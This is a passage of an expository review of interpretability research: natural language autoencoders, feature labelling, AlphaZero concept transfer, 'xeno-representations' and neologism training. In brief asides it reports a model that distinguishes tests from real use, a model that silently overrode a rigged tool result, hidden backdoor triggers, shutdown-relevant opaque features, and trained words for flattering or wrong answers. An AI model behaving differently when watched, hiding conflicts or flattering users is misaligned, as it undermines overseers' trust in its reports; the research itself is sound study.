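Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text, reordering its passages or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Dingeto measured how much of the reconstruction score survived different changes:

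| Change to the text | Score kept |
|---|---|
| paraphrase | 89% |
| hide the function words | 85% |
| replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| shuffle the words | 37% |
| hide the content words | 4% |

We would expect this if the reconstructor reads the text more or less as English. Word order also matters in NLAs, unlike in the J-lens, which produces unordered lists. Denamganaï likewise found that shuffling the words did about seven times as much damage as a typical paraphrase. But one in twenty paraphrases did a lot of damage, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

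When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite NLA texts to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, the FVE fell substantially. An NLA text often contains several incompatible guesses about what comes next, and together they may indicate a theme that isn't stated in any of them. The J-lens's "whale", "fish" and "submarine" seem to work the same way. A reader who takes such guesses literally will be misled, even though the text as a whole carries information.

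Private codes did appear in Dingeto's toy models, which read simple stories built from a template. In one story Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction was still very good, and it got worse when Dingeto changed "market" or "mirror". A reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer depended much less on such false words. All five pairs that Dingeto trained in the standard way developed codes like this. This shows that a grammatical sentence in ordinary words may not be a description of the activation. However, these models were tiny and had only a few dozen possible words, and the paraphrase tests make it unlikely that codes carry much of the information in the larger NLAs.

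### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that there would be a problem even without codes or invented details. They imagine a text that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half describes where the state occurs, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The second half describes what the state does, and the reconstruction may be just as good if we delete that half or replace it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

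Sometimes the second half will affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that it then gets credit for moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true. In their view, a high score shows that a text picks out an activation but not that the text is true, just as a witness can describe a suspect well enough to identify him and still be wrong about what he did.

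Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own data fit this. When they deleted false claims from the texts, the reconstruction worsened more if the claims were related to the topic than if they were unrelated. If the score measured truth, neither kind of false claim would raise it. The experiment tested only claims about the input, not claims about what the model is doing.

The argument is right about what the score measures, but it may understate what training encourages. Two activations can come from nearly the same context and differ only in what the model is about to do, such as whether it will rhyme with "rabbit" or "habit". The reconstructor can tell them apart only if the text mentions the plan. Training therefore rewards statements about what an activation does when nothing else would identify it. That incentive is missing in the "sorry" example, where the words in the context are enough to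 identify the activation.

A stronger reply is that the "rabbit" and "reward" edits test effects directly, so nobody has to rely on the score. Šekrst and Geld accept the edits as evidence but point out that the check comes from steering the model and watching its output. They add that the "reward" result fits several descriptions. The state could be a belief about what earns rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit might affect all three the same way.

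Other methods can also confirm a claim about what a state does. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The researchers then traced which features contributed to the reported number. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, contributed more than a feature for the 92 in the tool's result.

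So the reply works for claims about plans, intermediate results and other things that predict behaviour, but is much weaker for claims that a state is a belief or an intention. For instance, the checks on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 show that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but Šekrst and Geld note that this state could be tracking whether prompts look artificial.

They suggest that NLA reports list the two kinds of claim separately, and that researchers test claims of the second kind by editing them. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim is unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. But the steering formula above scales every difference to the same length, so even an edit that hardly affects the reconstruction will produce a strong steering vector. The test therefore needs a comparison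 with irrelevant edits or random directions.

### The missing 20 to 40 per cent

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained, but this figure does not measure how much of an activation can't be put into words.

More training would probably account for some of the unexplained variance. The FVE grew by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled, so the published figures depend partly on when the researchers stopped. Some of the unexplained variance may also be noise that doesn't affect what the model does.

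Some of the missing information is detail that the text had no room for. The verbalizer has to spend its few hundred words on whatever reduces the error most, so it may leave out an exact line length, even though that is easy to put into words. Bazzani and Mossing found direct evidence of this competition for space in Qwen3 8B. After 100 training steps, the texts often revealed which technique the model was using on a maths problem, or the period a passage of prose came from. With further training they did so less often, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer had been able to express this information, but apparently replaced it with content that reduced the error more.

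The remainder might also include things that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that models with a hidden trigger may be unable to state it even when other methods can detect it. But a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so this would be a limit of the model, not of language. Bazzani and Mossing's results show that the two limits can differ greatly. They asked Qwen3 8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA texts about its own activations than with the document itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the documents alone, so the smaller model's difficulty was not due to a limit of language.

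None of this rules out content that can't be put into words at all. The FVE can't detect such content, because it measures only how much of the variation the text recovers, not what the rest contains. A small remainder can still matter, as the word part of Claude's concept vectors is small but influential. Researchers could subtract the rebuilt activation from the real one to find the remainder, then remove it from the model. If the model behaved the same, the remainder would be mostly noise. Otherwise, they could look for the inputs on which it matters and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

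### Describing one feature at a time

Verbalizers can also describe vectors that no text produced. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the "king" and "queen" arithmetic with activations from four open models. At the best position, the verbalizer's text named the expected word in 80 to 87% of samples and almost never named the subtracted word. This can't be mere association with the last word added, such as "woman", because when that word's own activation never led to the target, the combination still did in 77 to 82% of samples. The verbalizer does follow the arithmetic, at least when the result corresponds to an ordinary word.

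An SAE feature is also a vector, so a verbalizer might be able to label it. Neuronpedia's developers tried this informally with NLAs and sometimes got passable labels. But when they gave the reconstructor a feature's short label, it almost always produced a vector unlike the feature's own.

*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model specifically for this task. *SAEVerbalizer* adds a feature's direction to the activations in an early layer of Gemma 3 27B and retrains the later layers to write the feature's label. The model sees no texts on which the feature is active. Training used 48,000 features whose existing Neuronpedia labels a judge model had approved. On new features, the judge then decided whether the generated label agreed with the existing one:

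| Features tested | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that met the standard for training | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that met a stricter standard | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 200 that met the stricter standard, from the start of the dictionary | 2.5% | 80.5% |

The last group may do best because the dictionary is a Matryoshka SAE, whose first features tend to be general. The judge was lenient and also accepted broader, narrower or closely associated labels. However, the existing labels came from top examples and can be wrong. One feature was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activity was always on the word "forever", so the model's label, "forever", is better. Another feature is active at the start of words like "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Its old label was "Gu followed by letters or syllables", and the model wrote "gu- prefix", so a direction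 can evidently be enough to recover a spelling pattern as well as a topic.

The model can also describe two features at once. Given the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, it wrote "love of coffee". This is a sensible guess, but the model itself had to add the "of" that relates the two features.

A more basic limitation comes from how the researchers chose their features. They inspected 200 random features from another layer of the same model, and for 155 of these the top examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. The filters were meant to keep features like these 23, just 11.5% of the sample, for training and testing. The scores therefore show that a model can learn to describe features that already have good descriptions. Given the direction of one of the 155, it will still write a short, confident phrase, but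 there is no good label to compare it with. Many of the 155 may be noise, or may have a pattern that the top examples don't reveal, but any features that we have no words for would be among them.

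## Chess ideas without a name, and the argument that some features have no human counterpart

The most thorough search for ideas that an AI system uses and people don't comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) extracted ideas from its activations that fit its games better than human games. They then tried to teach four of the world's best players some of these ideas without describing them. Chess suits this kind of test because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries and a player's skill is fairly easy to measure.

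### Finding an idea without knowing what it is

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and every position in a continuation produces an activation. Schut and colleagues took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high at every step:

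$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse continuation, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of $v$'s entries. Keeping this sum small sets most of the entries to zero. (A vector of zeros would meet the conditions as written, so in practice the calculation needs some margin.)

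Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The preferred continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 0), and the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) meets the conditions because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, but (0, 1) doesn't because 0 is less than 5. Many directions fit a single pair of continuations, so the researchers also compared the preferred continuation with other worse ones, some of which branch off a move or two later.

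This method finds $v$ without anyone having to say what it stands for, but most of the directions it finds are useless. Some stand for familiar chess ideas, and others apply to only one position. The researchers therefore concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve something the program had learned late. They then applied two filters.

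The first filter checked whether another AI could learn the idea. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the idea. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students trained this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

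The second filter was novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions from each set's activations. They kept an idea only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it with less error than those from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 survived both filters.

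An idea can pass the novelty filter even if people have words for it. A grandmaster might understand a plan but never play it because it looks bad.

### Four world champions

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four ideas. They first solved four puzzles per idea on their own, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. No one told the players what the ideas were.

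| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because those results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

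A bigger problem is that the paper describes no human control group. Some of the AI students trained on random positions, which in effect made them a control group, but none of the grandmasters did. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to distrust natural-looking moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players this good, because they always look for surprising moves. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

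### Words for the moves but not for the idea

The paper shows two puzzles for one of the ideas. In the first, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and, five moves later, sacrifices a pawn that was sheltering its own king.

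Each plan is easy enough to explain in ordinary chess terms, but saying what the two have in common is much harder. Schut and colleagues suggest that the idea is to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit a great many positions, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the idea. They also computed how the idea relates to named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The player who worked on this idea solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

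This looks like recognising a friend's face without being able to describe it. The description fails the identification test, while a few examples may have been enough for the player to handle new cases. However, the player might also score two out of four if the direction mixed several ideas and the player learned only one of them.

The experiment also didn't compare examples with written descriptions. The method produces no descriptions, and nobody gave the players a few pages of careful prose in place of the solved puzzles. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn something from examples without a description, but not that a description is impossible. Schut and colleagues think a truly new concept may need a new word, since existing words are always associated with old ideas.

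Much of what AlphaZero represents is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. The program was trained without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results for another chess model, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested how well they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in four of the model's eighteen layers. Accuracy reached about 80 to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65% by layer 15, which may be little better than guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. But a late layer has to represent the chosen move. If it mostly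 represented "move the knight to e5", information about the centre would be hard to detect there, even though the layer's main content would be very easy to describe.

### Missing words are usually harmless

Human languages lack basic words for many distinctions. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue ("goluboy") and darker blue ("siniy"), whereas English has only "blue". English speakers can still see the difference and can say "light blue".

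People may have far more concepts than words. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon*, argue that a word's usual meaning is only a starting point, from which the listener works out what the speaker has in mind. Washing a baby and washing lettuce are quite different actions, but people understand "wash" in both cases without needing a separate verb for each. If they are right, a single word can convey indefinitely many related concepts, depending on context.

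This is good news for free-text descriptions, because a text can convey more than its words encode. But it works only if readers can guess what the writer means, which they do by drawing on experience they share with the writer. They would have less of that experience to draw on if a feature grouped things in an unfamiliar way.

Smell is a harder case than colour, because people can tell many smells apart without being able to name them. Pierucci and colleagues point to AI models that map smells so that the distances between them match how similar people find them. They also mention electronic noses, which detect chemicals with an array of gas sensors and so distinguish them differently from a human nose. These devices may rely on distinctions that people can neither smell nor name, though a chemist might be able to say which molecules they separate.

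### The case for xeno-representations

The strong claim is that no description of any length would let a person understand some of what a model represents. Pierucci and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They use "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. If $M$ contains everything a model represents and uses, and $H$ the part of it that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are what is left:

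$$X = M \setminus H$$

A new combination of familiar ideas doesn't count. We can understand a mermaid because we know what people and fish are.

Their main point is that locating a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a representation is in the model, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it is about. They could still refer to it by a bare name.

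Pierucci and colleagues argue that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts because researchers have been looking in the wrong places. They compare the lack of unfamiliar ones to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. Many methods, such as *Network Dissection*, start from a human concept and search for it in the model. SAEs don't, but people tend to judge SAE features by whether they can label them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* similarly complains that published results showcase the most interpretable features and leave it unclear how many others there are. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, says that hardly anyone has studied concepts that are important to how a model works but don't fit human categories.

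The proposed search would work in the opposite direction:

1. Find a structure in the activations that recurs across different prompts and datasets.
2. Change it and measure the effect on some outcome $Y$, compared with the effect of random changes of the same size. The test should use new data and a procedure fixed in advance, so that researchers don't mistake a lucky find for a real effect.
3. Map how the structure relates to others, such as which ones are close to it and which transformations leave it unchanged.
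4. Try to describe it. It is a candidate if the descriptions stay poor or keep changing while the measurements stay the same.

In symbols, the second step asks whether

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

where $Z$ is the structure's value, $\delta$ is the change, and "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. The outcome can be something odd, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

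This is a sensible programme, but Pierucci and colleagues don't report carrying it out, and all of their xeno-representations are invented. Some are easy to describe, such as one that makes distant words share a letter, which they admit can be stated completely. A more interesting one is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how to read a law, a late step that changes a program's result, and a picture whose main object turns out to be part of the background. They say that "expectation violation" fits only roughly, but "something late changes how to take what came before" fits all five quite well. The feature might still represent something more specific, but we would need similar cases on which it is inactive to show this.

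They also ask what is halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the activations for the two, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} z_A + \tfrac{1}{2} z_B$$

is a perfectly good vector. Pierucci and colleagues accept that its existence means nothing unless the model does something with it. Grindrod said much the same about the point between salt and air conditioning.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a failure to describe something may only show that nobody has had the right idea yet. Before someone noticed the vertical rails, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" might have looked like a feature with no human counterpart. The features that track imprecise measurements made sense once Bhalla and colleagues grouped them. So the search could produce better and better candidates, but a single good description would rule out any one of them.

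Pierucci and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained to cooperate may be a likely source of candidates for features with no human counterpart. Earlier experiments found that agents that start out using human language can drift away from it when training rewards only success at a shared task. Training might also reshape the agents' internal representations to favour whatever helps them coordinate. This seems plausible, but a code that people can't read may still stand for ordinary things.

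### What the counting argument counts

The paper also has a mathematical argument that there are more possible properties than descriptions. A property here is any set of internal states, such as the states in which the model is representing Paris, or an arbitrary collection of states. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can list all finite strings, shortest first, so there are only as many descriptions as whole numbers. If a model has infinitely many possible states, a theorem of Cantor's implies that there are more sets of states than whole numbers, so some properties have no description.

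The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a mercury thermometer. If the mercury can stand at any height within a range, there are uncountably many sets of heights, and most of them have no description. This doesn't show that thermometers represent things beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a model doesn't use most sets of its states, and they say that only experiments can show which ones it does use.

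Real models don't have infinitely many states either, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Suppose an activation has three numbers, each 0 or 1. It then has 8 possible states and 2⁸ = 256 properties. We can describe any property with eight bits, each recording whether one of the states has that property. Every property can therefore be described, though at least one needs all eight bits, because there are only 255 shorter strings.

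For a realistic activation with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the number of states is

$$2^{4{,}096 \times 16} = 2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}$$

and describing an arbitrary property takes about that many bits. No one could ever write this down, and nearly all properties have no description that is much shorter. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that with finite precision their argument becomes one about the length of descriptions.

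Unlike arbitrary properties, features have exact descriptions of manageable size. The condition for an SAE feature to be active at a given layer consists of a direction and an offset, which is 4,097 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. More complicated representations can be described exactly by the model's weights plus instructions on where to look, because a model can use only what its weights compute. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

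These descriptions identify a representation without explaining what it is about. But the counting argument uses "description" in this same weak sense, and one of the paper's examples is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". Anything the proposed experiments could locate would have a description of this kind, even in a model with infinitely many states. So the properties that the argument proves indescribable can't include any xeno-representation that researchers could find, and the argument doesn't show whether people could understand the ones researchers do find.

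The remaining question is whether people can understand the descriptions. Some may be too long to read, such as a list of a million exceptions, and others may be short enough to read but impossible to understand. For example, someone could read the 4,097 numbers aloud in an afternoon and learn nothing about what the feature stands for.

### Can every thought be put into words?

Jerrold Katz, who worked on the dictionary entry for "bachelor", held that every human thought can be expressed by some sentence in any human language. If so, anything we can say in one language can be translated into any other without loss of meaning. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a blog post that defends this view, treats a missing word as a gap in vocabulary that speakers can fill at any time by coining a word and defining it with words they already have. Katz's thesis allows the translation to be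 much longer than the original.

This works well for "übermorgen", which English speakers can define as "the day after tomorrow", but less well for words like "paint", which may have no exact definition. People would have to learn such a word partly from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas. *Philosophy and Translatability*, a dissertation on the dispute, reports that linguists' counterexamples seriously weaken the case for Katz's principle as he worded it, but that the evidence is hard to interpret and a slightly weaker principle might be true.

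Katz's thesis also concerns only thoughts that people can have, so it could be true whether or not some features stand for things that people can't think about at all.

The philosopher Donald Davidson made a more general argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). If we can't translate anything some creatures seem to say, or make out anything they believe, mean or want, we have no reason to think that their noises are a language. Partial failure to translate is also weak evidence that speakers have different concepts. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar kind of boat. We will probably decide that the friend uses the word differently, because we assume that most of what people say about things in front of them is true. Interpretation always relies on assuming such broad agreement, so we can't sharply separate differences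 in concepts from differences in beliefs.

Pierucci and colleagues could reply that we have a kind of evidence about features that Davidson didn't consider. We can't open up a foreign speaker and adjust a single concept, but we can adjust a single feature in a model and see what changes. A change would show that the feature matters, even if we couldn't translate it.

But something can matter to a system without representing anything, as a fan belt matters to a car. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must use this information. It must also be possible for the pattern to misrepresent an input, so that inserting the pattern when the input lacks the property makes the model treat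 the input as having it. We can test the third condition for "plural noun" because we know which words are plural nouns. If we don't know what property a pattern stands for, we can't tell when it is wrong.

So Davidson's point holds in a limited form. Experiments could show that a structure is stable and has effects, but to show that it represents something, we need at least a partial idea of what that is. A structure might still represent something we have no idea of, but we couldn't establish that it does. A partial idea may also be enough. In the chess case, players could find out when they were wrong by checking AlphaZero's preferred moves, even though nobody could define the idea behind them.

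Other philosophers have asked the same question about reality as a whole. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether there are truths that creatures like us can't think or say. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that the idea of a truth whose structure humans can't represent is incoherent. Even if that is right, it may not show that humans can describe every feature, because anyone can represent the structure of "This text has property F" without knowing what F is.

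### Do different models represent the same things?

A more empirical reason for optimism is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if they train on different kinds of data. Humans live in the same reality, so the models might converge on something like our concepts.

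The evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much less convergence overall. The models were still similar in which concepts were close neighbours. For example, two models might both place violas and cellos closest to violins but differ on whether music as a whole is closer to mathematics or to dance. Gröger and colleagues call their revised view the "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

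Agreement about neighbours could be enough for many descriptions, since we often explain something by saying what it resembles. But as Pierucci and colleagues point out, models can agree with each other without agreeing with us. Two models could draw the same distinction even if people have no concept for it. Most language models also learn from text that people wrote, so the concepts they share with us could simply come from that text. The human chess concepts found in AlphaZero are better evidence, because it learned without human games. However, AlphaZero and people play by the same rules on a board with 64 squares, and there may be more ways to divide the rest of the world into concepts.

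### The conjecture that nothing important is alien

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from those that people could never understand, which they call "alien concepts". By this definition, the ideas that the grandmasters learned were new but not alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI models have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, a view they call "Explanatory Optimism". In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. They may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Which kinds of intelligence are suitable depends on an "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

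They acknowledge that they have no argument that the conjecture is true. They say interpretability research needs something like it, because researchers can't explain a model to people who can't understand most of its concepts. This need is a good reason to hope that the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. By analogy, any intelligence above a certain level might be able to understand any other. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea what a particular feature represents.

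The weak version may also be too weak for some purposes. A model could be 99% understandable while the other 1% determines whether it obeys an instruction to shut down. The weak version would still be enough for everyday uses.

The chess experiment suggests a way to look for counterexamples. Researchers could take a feature that has a clear effect but no good description, and show experts a few hundred inputs that activate it and a few hundred similar ones that don't. The experts would then predict its activity on new inputs, and a control group would practise on a different feature. If the experts succeeded, the feature would not be alien, even if they couldn't explain their predictions. If they failed despite long training and good tools, that would be some evidence that the feature is alien, though it might also be noise. To rule out noise, the researchers could run the same test on another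 AI model, as Schut and colleagues did before they asked any grandmasters.

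## New words for models and their concepts

Schut and colleagues suspected that a truly new chess concept might need a new word. One of them, Been Kim, has since helped to extend this idea beyond chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for concepts they want to teach a model and concepts they want to learn from it.

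### From different concepts to new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. Even when they seem to share a concept, such as "high-quality code", the model's version probably covers somewhat different cases. Understanding and controlling a model are therefore problems of communication. When people often need to discuss something that takes a paragraph to explain, they coin a word for it, and Hewitt and colleagues think people should do the same with models. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

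A good new word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one person's table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" fall in between. The learner must also be able to understand the concept, which is one reason to teach AlphaZero's ideas to world champions rather than beginners.

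By these standards, most features would never get a word. Nobody could learn 34 million new words, and few would come up in conversation. The proposal makes more sense for a few important concepts.

A new word might also discourage people from assuming that a model thinks as they do. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it represents "sentimentₘ", with an "m" for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment. This is useful, but the label doesn't describe the difference.

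They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. Better performance alone doesn't imply a wider gap, because a chess program could beat everyone by applying familiar ideas and calculating more accurately.

The paper also considers the objection that we already have all the words we need, and concedes that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. The title is therefore stronger than the argument, which supports new words as a convenience and a safeguard but doesn't show that ordinary language can't express what models represent.

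### How a model learns a new word

A language model has a table with one vector for each token. To add a word, researchers add one vector to this table, use the word in ordinary prompts, and adjust only the new vector until the model responds as intended. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

Each training example has a prompt that includes the word, a chosen answer $y_c$ that fits the intended meaning, and a rejected answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Let $r(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an answer's probability. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

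$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c) - r(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.2. The first term shrinks as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly over the rejected one. This can happen even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. For example, if $r(y_c)$ is −10 and $r(y_r)$ is −30, the first term drops from 0.69 to 0.02, although the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The second term prevents this by rising when the chosen answer becomes less likely, here from 0.69 to 2.13. Early experiments without the second term produced degenerate text.

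### Length, variety and "goodₘ"

Hewitt and colleagues first tried this on Gemma 2B, a small model that was bad at writing long answers. When they asked it in plain English to "ensure" that an answer had 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, its answers were never the right length. They were the right length much more often when "ensure" was replaced with a new word, trained on answers of the right length. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, the model wrote only 344 with "ensure" but reached the minimum with the new word, partly by adding a troubleshooting section.

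The second word was for variety. They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. If it guesses number $i$ with probability $p_i$, and each number is equally likely to be correct, its chance of success within $n$ guesses is

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \big(1 - (1 - p_i)^n\big).$$

Guessing each number with equal probability gives a 69% chance of being right at least once in 10 guesses, and over 99% in 40. But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% in 100 guesses. Adding a new word, trained on sets of differing answers to general questions, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

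Both of these words convey human ideas to the model, while the third, "goodₘ", was meant to convey one of the model's ideas to people. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers. Answers averaged a rating of 3.8 when the request was for "extremely goodₘ" ones, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not goodₘ, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and its lowest-rated answers were often refusals. This tells people something about Gemma's standards, but they could have learned it from the ratings, and it is easy to say in English.

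### Asking a model what its word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer in the newer Gemma 3 4B. They then asked the model what each word meant, although its training had included no descriptions of the words. They checked the descriptions with an effect test, putting each one in the word's place in the prompt and measuring whether the model behaved the same way.

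They tried single synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed those answers into one instruction. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training answers. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word brought Gemma's average down to 1.9, which is 98% of the way to the training average.

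| Kind of answer | New word | Best synonym | Longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 24% | 39% |
| short | 105% | 58% | 110% |
| single sentence | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| uses "like" a lot | 103% | 5% | 32% |
| flattering | 103% | 33% | 100% |
| refuses to answer | 95% | 44% | 76% |
| wrong | 103% | 24% | 127% |
| average | 92% | 39% | 83% |

Some of the descriptions were accurate. Gemma explained that answers of the single-sentence kind were complete, self-contained and exactly one sentence long.

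Other scores were higher than Gemma's descriptions justified. Gemma described the "like" answers as focusing on individual elements, but some of its replies used "like" in almost every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included this habit in the instruction. The same may have happened with flattery. Gemma called flattering answers stilted and overly formal, or playful and indirect, but it kept praising the questioner's brilliant mind. The 100% score for flattery may therefore show only that Gemini can recognise it.

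The score of 127% for wrong answers is also misleading. The training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description called for random words, stray characters and misspellings. It scored well because gibberish counts as wrong. Someone who relied on it would watch for gibberish and could miss a confident falsehood. As with an NLA's reconstruction score, a description can do well on this test without being true.

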